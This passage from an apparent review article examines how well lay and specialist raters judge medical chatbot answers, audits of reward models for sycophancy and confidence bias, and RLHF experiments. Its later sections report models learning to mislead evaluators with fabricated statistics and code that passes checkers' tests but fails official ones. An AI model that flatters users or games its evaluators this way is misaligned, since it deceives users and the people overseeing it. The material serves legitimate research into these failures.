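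The order of the questions may have helped too. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and in the numbered list the wrong answer is always the second of the three about a problem, so participants would have read a correct answer to nearly the same question just before it. They rejected the last two wrong answers most often, perhaps because of practice or because heartburn and fever are familiar. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician, and did not ask about participants' education or profession, so a few of the people who spotted the mistakes may have been nurses.

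#### Tone and disclaimers

A confident tone is the obvious suspect for what lay raters go by when they lack knowledge. In this survey it seemed to do very little. The AI tool wrote eight of the answers in a confident style and seven in a tentative one. Averaged over the exchanges, participants' ratings of how confident the chatbot sounded were:

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
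| Correct advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Wrong advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

How confident the advice seemed to participants depended on its accuracy and hardly on its wording. The survey is therefore a weak test of tone's influence, because participants couldn't be swayed by a difference they didn't notice. The researchers had not checked beforehand that the two styles came across differently.

Participants were also more willing to follow wrong advice when the wording was tentative (an average of 3.7) than when it was confident (2.6). A hedged false claim such as "probably just eye strain" may be harder to reject than a flat one such as "never dangerous". But the tentative wrong answers were about chest pain and headache, while the confident ones were about rashes, heartburn and fever, so the illness could explain the difference just as well as the wording.

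Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after advice with a disclaimer, and between 41% and almost 90% after advice without one. The disclaimers varied in wording and strength, and the survey did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so it can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

### From ratings to rankings

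These experiments do not show directly how someone would rank two answers, but a simple assumption gives a rough conversion. Suppose that a rater judges each answer on its own. If she accepts one and rejects the other, she ranks the accepted one first. If she accepts both or rejects both, she guesses. Then

share of pairs ranked correctly = (share of correct answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

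This gives (95% + 13%)/2, or 54%, for Shekar and colleagues. It gives (75% + 77%)/2, or 76%, for Denecke and Gabarron if we count neutral responses as rejections.

The raters could rank 54% of pairs correctly despite accepting 87% of the doubtful answers because they accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts contain very little information in either direction. A high false positive rate is dangerous for a patient who acts on the advice, but the effect on training depends on whether raters accept wrong answers more often than correct ones. A pool that ranks 54% of pairs correctly is close to the guessing case, but the correct answer would keep a small lead.

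But an average can hide systematic error. Lay raters who ranked 80% of pairs correctly on half of the questions and 28% on the other half would also average 54%, and a reward model could learn to score the wrong answers higher on the second half. The overdose question was chosen because its true answer is counterintuitive, but Shekar and colleagues used ordinary questions from a website and report averages for whole groups of answers, so their results can't show how often lay people reliably prefer a particular false answer.

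Seeing two answers side by side could also change the outcome. If one answer recommends hospital and the other recommends rest, the rater learns that one of them must be wrong and may look it up. Or she may find it easier to choose by style. Another reason not to apply these figures directly to RLHF is that none of the models in these experiments had trained on these participants' approval, and such training can make a model's errors harder to spot.

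### What specialist knowledge adds

To find out how much expertise helps, researchers need lay people and specialists to judge the same answers. In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this with questions from three existing collections: one drawn from articles on a British health website, one of questions the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and one of short consumer questions about medicines, such as how many milligrams of oxycodone amount to an overdose. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to write plausible but false answers to about three quarters of the questions.

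The study then recruited 30 people with at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine and 30 people with no such background, all native English speakers in the UK. Three people from each group judged each batch of 50 answers in two hours, or under two and a half minutes per answer.

The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "false" and "not false". Each F1 score combines how often a verdict is right when someone gives it with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is a better guide here than accuracy because someone who called every answer false would be right about 74% of the time but would have a macro-F1 of only about 0.43. Specialists scored 0.70 overall and lay people 0.57. On the medication questions, the scores were 0.71 and 0.57.

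The gap might be larger for purely factual mistakes. GPT-3.5 produced three kinds of false answer in roughly equal numbers: some contradicted established facts, some contradicted themselves, and some strayed from the question. A careful reader can catch a self-contradiction without medical knowledge. Agarwal and colleagues do not report the human scores by kind of mistake, so it isn't clear how much catching self-contradictions helped the lay group.

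The specialists said they combined what they knew with trusted sources, such as the clinical reference works UpToDate and BMJ Best Practice and the WebMD and NHS websites. Anyone can read much of this material, so lay raters with more time and a clear instruction to look things up might close some of the gap with specialists.

An older test from outside medicine suggests that this would not always work. For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues collected hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour on each question on average. The gap is partly by design,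 because the questions were meant to be hard to look up and their writers earned bonuses when experts got them right and non-experts didn't. Still, the non-experts were far better educated and had far more time than a typical rater.

All of these results can be put on the ranking scale. The formula above is the same as macro-recall, which Agarwal and colleagues report. *GPQA* requires a different assumption, that people either know the answer or guess. Scoring 34% on four options then means knowing the answer 12% of the time, and someone who knows 12% and guesses the rest would rank 56% of pairs correctly.

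| Material | Without specialist training | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's answers (Shekar and colleagues) | 54% | – |
| Common symptoms (Denecke and Gabarron) | 76% | – |
| Health articles (Agarwal and colleagues) | 75% | 84% |
| Medication questions (Agarwal and colleagues) | 61% | 73% |
| Letters from the public (Agarwal and colleagues) | 54% | 58% |
| *GPQA* | 56% | 77% |

These figures are implied rather than measured, and small differences between them mean little. No group without specialist training falls below 50%, so on average these raters seem more like guessers with some knowledge than people who are reliably fooled by wrong answers. Specialists do better in every available comparison, but they are less reliable than the worked examples assumed. If 40% of raters are informed and their accuracy drops from 90% to 73%, the other raters need an accuracy of about 35%, up from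 about 23%, to keep the right answer ahead.

### How far specialists agree

Most studies take specialists' verdicts as gold labels, so it is worth asking how often two specialists give the same verdict. A simple percentage can mislead. If 95% of answers contain no error, two people who mark everything as correct without reading it will agree every time. Statisticians therefore use measures that allow for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

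κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but works with disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also handles more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which near misses should count as smaller disagreements. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and less than 0 for agreement worse than chance. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to rely on.

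For *MEDHALU*, Agarwal and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.83 between their experts' labels and those the researchers had assigned when they requested the false answers. Because three quarters of the answers were false, a kappa that high would require agreement on more than 90% of all the answers. Yet the experts' accuracy in the main results is between 59% and 81%. The two figures can hardly describe the same yes-or-no judgement, and the paper does not explain the difference.

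#### Facts in isolation

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts evaluate answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, with and without a system that fetches medical documents for the model to use. The experts carried out several tasks, and two of them independently repeated each task on a sample.

Agreement (alpha) was 0.93 for matching a model's references to the documents it had received, 0.76 for judging whether a document supported a required statement, and 0.74 for judging whether an answer included one. It was only 0.51 for judging whether a model's statement was factually correct, based on 972 statements. The tasks with higher agreement mainly involve comparing one text with another. Kim and colleagues explain the lower figure by noting that clinicians also draw on background knowledge and experience, which differ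 between people, when they judge whether a statement is true.

They argue that comparisons between models are still reliable, because the same expert judged all four models' answers to a question. This is reasonable, and it applies to rankings too. An expert who is generally too strict will be too strict with both answers in a pair, so their order won't change. But having the same expert judge both answers doesn't correct for a false belief about a drug, because she will favour whichever answer repeats it.

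#### Facts inside long answers

Raters usually see whole answers, which may contain one false claim among a dozen true ones. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied what people miss in such answers. They collected chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and divided them into short sections. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgement.

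On sections read by more than one annotator, pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time, but alpha was only about 0.15. In nearly all of these agreements, both annotators found no error. There were only six sections in which every annotator found one.

The researchers also used GPT-5 to look for errors. They then had new reviewers, some of them medical experts and others professional fact checkers, decide whether 834 of the sections contained errors. The annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5 on almost all of these sections. An individual annotator had caught only 21% of the sections that the medical experts judged to have errors, and 20% of those that the fact checkers did. When annotators did mark an error, they were right 87% of the time by the medical experts' standard and 75% by the fact checkers'.

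Annotators from all three backgrounds, including the medical professionals, missed most of the errors. Not all of these errors were trivial. In 35% of their first judgements, made before reading anyone else's comments, the expert reviewers said the section contained a major error. But the reviewers applied a slightly different standard from the annotators, sometimes counting missing information or faulty references, which the annotators' instructions had left out. They also read comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before their final verdict, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them.

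GPT-5 had flagged 71% of the sections that the experts judged erroneous and 80% of those that the fact checkers did. These figures overstate how well it finds errors, because its flags largely determined which sections the reviewers saw. In new runs whose findings had not gone to the reviewers, it did worse but still caught far more errors than a single annotator did.

The reviewers did not agree all that well either. Two medical experts independently judged 114 sections. They agreed that 90 contained an error and that 2 did not, and disagreed about the other 22. This is 81% agreement, but alpha is only 0.05 because random verdicts would agree almost as often. Of the experts' 228 verdicts, 202 were "error" and 26 were "no error". Two people giving verdicts at random in those proportions would disagree about 20.3% of the time. The experts disagreed 19.3% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 19.3/20.3,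 or about 0.05.

The reviewers received only the disputed cases, most of which turned out to contain an error. That left little room to beat chance, so the result does not show that medical experts judge facts at random. Kim and colleagues did not restrict their sample to disputes, so their alpha of 0.51 is probably a better guide to ordinary statements. Some cases were still hard for the medical experts, who said in 12% of their judgements that they would need to do more research.

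Cecil and Freedman also compared the annotators' overall rating of each answer with the share of its sections that contained errors. The correlation was −0.39, so answers with a larger share of flawed sections tended to get lower ratings, but the relationship was loose. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". This may be the paper's most worrying result for training from preferences, because a rater who ranks answers judges each one as a whole and has no particular reason to examine it line by line.

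GPT-5 also flagged sections that the original annotators had passed in MedExpert, a dataset covering pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of the flagged sections they reviewed. Some errors were harmless, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus. But an incorrect claim about how much vaginal bleeding is normal after the procedure could lead a patient to ignore a complication.

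#### Disagreement on principle

Specialists can also disagree because they want different things from an answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric with eight five-point scales and practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

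Agreement between the raters was poor. The main measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Alpha was 0.15 overall and −0.20 for whether the model made its limits clear. Raters disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on ADHD, though disagreement did not vary enormously between topics.

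Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had thought-out reasons for their ratings. One looked first at whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient with answers that seemed safe. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. The third emphasized the user's cultural and social situation, which a chatbot has no access to, and therefore wanted the chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did so, and this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for making limits clear. Of the answers the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third gave 96% a 2.

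Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that none of the experts believes in. For rankings, the problem may be less severe than the figures suggest. Both alpha and the intraclass correlation they used count a difference in strictness as disagreement, but a psychiatrist who gave every answer one point less than her colleague would still put the answers in the same order. The four models may also have produced fairly similar answers, which lowers any measure of this kind. But strictness doesn't explain all the disagreement. Someone who gives nearly every answer a 2 has no basis for ranking most pairs on that scale, while a colleague who uses the whole upper half of the scale does.

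Whether these findings apply to a drug question depends on what the specialists are judging. No school of toxicology would defend answer B in the overdose example, but toxicologists could reasonably disagree about how alarming the correct answer should sound. In the psychiatrists' ratings, though, even the scale for correctness, defined as whether an answer fitted the clinical evidence, had an alpha of only 0.07. The psychiatrists may have let their general opinion of an answer influence each score. Their ratings of how severe a harm would be and how likely it was had a correlation of 0.91, although these are different questions. A rubric alone does not prevent this, which is also relevant to benchmarks such as HealthBench that rely on physicians' criteria.

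### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some raters contradict their own earlier judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people rated AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a scale up to 100. One person in PRISM rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons between requests that meant the same thing.

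Less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average, which is why removing the most inconsistent ones changed so many majority verdicts on harm. If we take the consistent raters as the standard, this inconsistency is a source of systematic error. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little about who was inconsistent, so a developer could not use them to screen these raters out. It is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

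The 18.6% of verdicts that changed should not be read as a rate of factual error. PluriHarms raters judge how harmful a request is, which has no gold label, so a changed verdict may not be a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people's preferences to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. Many people have no settled view on how harmful an unusual request is, but a question about a drug has a correct answer even if the rater has never thought about it.

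A consistency check could still be useful for drug questions, but it would catch only some of the raters who lack knowledge. In the earlier example, 40% of raters know about paracetamol and are right 90% of the time. Suppose a developer asks everyone to rank the overdose answers twice and keeps only the people who choose the same answer both times, and that slips and guesses are independent between the two occasions. If the other 60% guess, half of them drop out, and the share of choices that are correct rises from 66% to about 75%. If the other 60% firmly believe the wrong answer, they all pass. The check then removes only informed raters who slipped once, and the correct share falls slightly, from 36% to 35%.

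## Audits of preference data and reward models

Auditors try to find out why raters or a reward model prefer one answer to another. They vary one feature of an answer, such as its tone, while holding its correctness fixed, and check whether the preference changes. If a reward model scores "the dose was harmless" higher than "I think the dose was harmless", its reward depends partly on tone.

An auditor who has only a set of existing rankings can't change the answers. She has to label their features and look for statistical patterns, but features often occur together. For example, a long answer may also be more complete. With a trained reward model, she can write new answers for it to score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time. Rewriting also introduces small unintended changes, so the paper used the model again to turn the exaggerated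 answer back into a plain one, then compared the two rewrites. Ideally, they differ only in the feature under study.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and sometimes told the models to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers who didn't see these instructions then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

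| Style of answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three kinds of answers, the assertive ones had the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The researchers found errors about eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did in assertive answers, and less than twice as often in cautious ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

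Unlike the participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, a separate group of raters here clearly noticed the difference in tone.

The instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as their style, so the experiment did not quite hold correctness fixed. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' own labels correct for this, but the 300 answers covered five styles, with about 60 answers each. None of the tasks was medical, and the researchers don't claim that their labels are strictly unbiased.

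Other crowdworkers rated each answer's overall quality, a task closer to preference ranking. Quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68. In a related experiment, factual errors that crowdworkers reported lowered quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. A rater with the same priorities could easily rank a wrong answer about a drug above an honest "I don't know".

### Agreement with the user

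Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited both rankings and a reward model. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness rankings for 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

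"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" collected 266 common misconceptions and used prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user's mistake, above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

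The 95% measures more than a preference for agreement, because the two answers differed in persuasiveness as well as correctness. The researchers used another reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts for each sycophantic answer, while the bare corrections gave no details. The comparison is therefore a better model of the overdose pair, where the wrong answer also reads well, than of sycophancy in general.

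Crowdworkers without internet access compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken beliefs were the users', not the crowdworkers' own, so crowdworkers who chose wrong answers presumably found them convincing rather than flattering. Lay raters' apparent preference for agreement may therefore come partly from a lack of knowledge.

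In a newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker preference for agreement across three sets of human rankings. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than its rival did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

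Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in general don't seem to want flattery, but some groups reward it on some topics.

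Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even well-judged rankings could mislead a reward model. If most users' claims are true, raters will be right to prefer answers that agree, and the model may learn that agreement earns a higher score. It could then favor answers that agree with a user who says that feeling well means the overdose was harmless. The paper's main breakdown leaves out invalid factual claims like this one. The audit also relied on a language model to judge both the users' claims and the answers, although its verdicts matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases.

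### Length, format and stated confidence

Audits of reward models from 2025 and 2026 still find that superficial features such as length affect scores, though not always in the expected direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. An older model picked the plain correct answer over the wrong one no more often than chance, but did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Such a reward model could penalise the correct overdose answer for explaining why the user still feels well.

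*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that models preferred the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the lists too, so this preference is less clearly a fault. Jargon and vagueness are more worrying, because reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs for these features.

Reward models chose the more sycophantic version about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), while language models prompted to act as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaces lay raters with a model judge could therefore make sycophancy worse. All these comparisons use human preference as the standard, though, so they don't show how often the models favoured a false answer.

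For confidence, there are tests with known correct answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical answers with a high or a low confidence score attached, and every reward model tested leaned towards the high score. Fein and colleagues instead put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and maths. They argue that a reward model capable of judging the question should score the four possible combinations in this order:

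correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

All five reward models broke the order by preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. When the researchers removed the internal signal associated with hedging, the models preferred hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly and direct answers on those they had ranked correctly. This suggests the models had some information about which answers were doubtful, but their preference for directness had hidden it. Mistaking wrong answers for correct ones therefore probably doesn't fully explain why they preferred the direct versions.

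### Medical answers with specialist labels

Most of these audits use everyday questions, for which a reward model may have learned the facts well. Medicine is a harder test. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, such as scans and tissue slides, each with two model-written answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer for accuracy, relevance, overall quality and three other criteria. Then 32 models that can read images judged the same pairs by the same criteria.

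Open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters agreed with the doctors between 51% and 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some models built for medicine also did little better than chance, and the best commercial models scored only moderately. The commercial models included GPT-4o and o1, which newer systems have since overtaken, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current judges perform. A model may also have chosen wrongly because it misread an image rather than because it lacked medical knowledge.

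The doctors' labels are hard to assess. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer they checked, but with only two options to choose from, two of them had to agree. All three agreed in most cases for most criteria, which is better evidence that the labels are reliable.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the mistake in a chain of medical reasoning. Process reward models need this ability because they score each step instead of the whole answer. The researchers used language models to plant errors of 14 types in correct chains, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. In one example, the faulty chain includes an invented blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis, immature teratoma (a type of ovarian tumour), so a rater who checked only the final answer would miss the error.

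As in *MEDHALU*, the main score is macro-F1, here calculated over faulty and correct steps. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4%, the highest of 20 general and medical models prompted to do the task. A much smaller process reward model, trained on similar examples that physicians had checked, scored 86.6%, but it still missed about a third of the errors in which a safety check was absent and nearly half of those in which the reasoning skipped a necessary earlier step. Such omissions matter for overdoses too, because a model can fail to ask how much paracetamol the user took without writing anything false.

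On a blinded sample of 5,763 steps, pairs of physicians agreed 84.7% of the time about whether a step was wrong, with a kappa of 0.69. That is much better than the alpha of 0.51 that Kim and colleagues found for factual statements, perhaps because a planted error is easier to recognize than one a model makes on its own. The final cases may also be easier to judge than real disputes. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which excluded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate cases. Some of those physicians may have been mistaken, but others may have seen a problem that the models missed, and a specialist adds most in those cases.

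Neither benchmark gives separate results for drug questions. Ding and colleagues break down their scores by organ, and Zheng and colleagues break down their main results by type of error. The benchmarks also don't separate a reward for correct medicine from a reward for confident writing.

### Four versions of the paracetamol answer

An auditor could separate the two by applying the order that Fein and colleagues propose to the overdose question. She would write four answers for the reward model to score:

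- Correct and confident: "Feeling well does not rule out liver injury. You urgently need a blood test and treatment."
- Correct and hedged: the same two sentences after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think this is right."
- Wrong and hedged: the sentence below, after the same opening.
- Wrong and confident: "Your lack of symptoms shows that the dose was harmless."

The hedge has to express doubt without changing the advice. Adding "but check with a doctor" would make the wrong answer partly right, and changing "urgently need" to "might want" would make the correct answer worse medical advice. The auditor should also match the two claims in length and add a neutral opening to the confident versions, about as long as the hedge, so that hedged answers aren't longer. A toxicologist should confirm that each finished answer is still correct or wrong as intended.

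The scores below are invented to show four patterns she might find. Only the differences within a column matter.

| Version | Ideal order | Knows the facts but rewards tone | Rewards only tone | Has learned the misconception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correct, hedged | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, hedged | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, confident | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

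The most useful comparison is between the hedge's effects on the scores of the correct and wrong answers. If the hedge lowers both scores, the reward model is rewarding tone. If it lowers the wrong answer's score and raises the correct one's, the reward model has probably learned that the lack of symptoms means safety. In the second case, correcting for tone would leave the misconception in place.

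Suppose a reward model scores a correct answer one point above a wrong one when both have the same tone, but scores a confident wrong answer half a point above a hedged correct one. It would pass an ordinary accuracy test that compares answers with the same tone. An auditor would find its bias toward confident answers only by comparing hedged correct answers with confident wrong ones.

An accident of wording could skew the result from a single question, so she would need many questions and several phrasings of each hedge. She could also show the four versions to lay raters, one pair per person. If the raters and the reward model show the same pattern, the reward model probably learned it from people like them. If only the reward model favours the confident wrong answer, the problem more likely arose in training.

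### From the reward to the policy

An audit shows what a reward model favours, but the reward model's effect on a policy also depends on what the policy tends to write. For example, suppose a reward model favours correct answers but gives more weight to a confident tone, and the starting model answers correctly 70% of the time. If the starting model always sounds confident, the formula for the best policy with β = 0.2 raises the share of correct answers to over 99%. If the starting model instead hedges its correct answers and states its wrong ones confidently, the same reward model reduces that share to 16%.

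Results from real reward models are mixed too. Sharma and colleagues measured how often a model repeated a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. The model did this less often when the Claude 2 reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, but more often as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. The two tests started from different models and used different prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of the method. Still, an audit of the reward model alone could not have predicted both results.

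Fixing a fault that an audit finds can create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with reinforcement learning and subtracted reward for each extra token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. Accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice questions. When they trained the model without the length penalty, its confidence and trivia accuracy did not change.

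Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of audit answers can always distinguish a successful fix from one that moves the fault elsewhere or does more harm than good. This holds even if the auditor knows the true value of every answer, because the trained policy may favour answers that are rare in the set. They therefore recommend testing what the reward model selects from at least two different policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published fixes they reviewed included enough evidence to show that it worked.

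A fault in a finished model may also predate preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one test, which challenged the models' correct answers to maths and medical questions, preference training made two of the three models less likely to give in. All three models used DPO or a similar method, so the study doesn't test the effect of training a policy against a separate reward model.

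## Training experiments with raters who cannot check the answer

The lay and specialist readers in the earlier studies judged answers from models that had not been trained on those readers' approval. Training experiments add that step by rewarding a model for answers that a poorly informed judge likes. Researchers then measure how often people approve of the new answers and how often the answers are right.

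### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known correct answers. The first was reading comprehension, using multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept that answer and the wrong one with the most votes, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task was solving programming problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

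The experiment used three training rewards, each meant to approximate ordinary human judgement. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages, and another on Chatbot Arena's general rankings. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts. The policies were 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

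Human evaluators then judged the models' output from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could consult. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. Unlike typical lay raters, they had the right skills but too little time for a thorough check, so the time limit serves as a proxy for missing knowledge.

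| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena rankings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three setups. The false positive rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before-and-after comparison is between two wrong answers to the same question.

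In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If half of this model's answers were right, evaluators would rank only 41.5% of pairs correctly. In the earlier studies, no group without specialist training had an implied ranking accuracy below 50%. A developer who then collected a second round of rankings, as Anthropic did weekly for its early assistant, would be training on judgements that favour the wrong answer more often than the right one.

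Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three setups, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Evaluators also did not put less effort into checking the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes for both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

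Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the gold labels and had people evaluate the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This control suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong answers more convincing.

#### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

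The models invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made the invented evidence more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong choice with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's arguments were also consistent, whereas before training they sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong choice, and its faulty causal reasoning was harder to spot. The equivalent for the overdose question would be an answer B that cites an invented hospital study in which everyone without symptoms at twelve hours recovered.

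Wrong programs changed in a similar way. Before training, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. They also contained fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had trouble reading the code and relied on their tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

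Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. They used a close variant of a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that developers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their model, the variant did little better than chance.

### What the reward model and the policy never received

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) for the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, re-examines the experiment. They had meant to build on the original work and first reproduced part of it. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy on the reading task fell slightly. But the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, on about 98% of questions.

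The code contained a likely explanation. It kept only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, so the policy usually received just the opening of a long story. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two choices and the argument, but no part of the story. The original paper's main text does not discuss this, although an appendix table lists the inputs without the passage.

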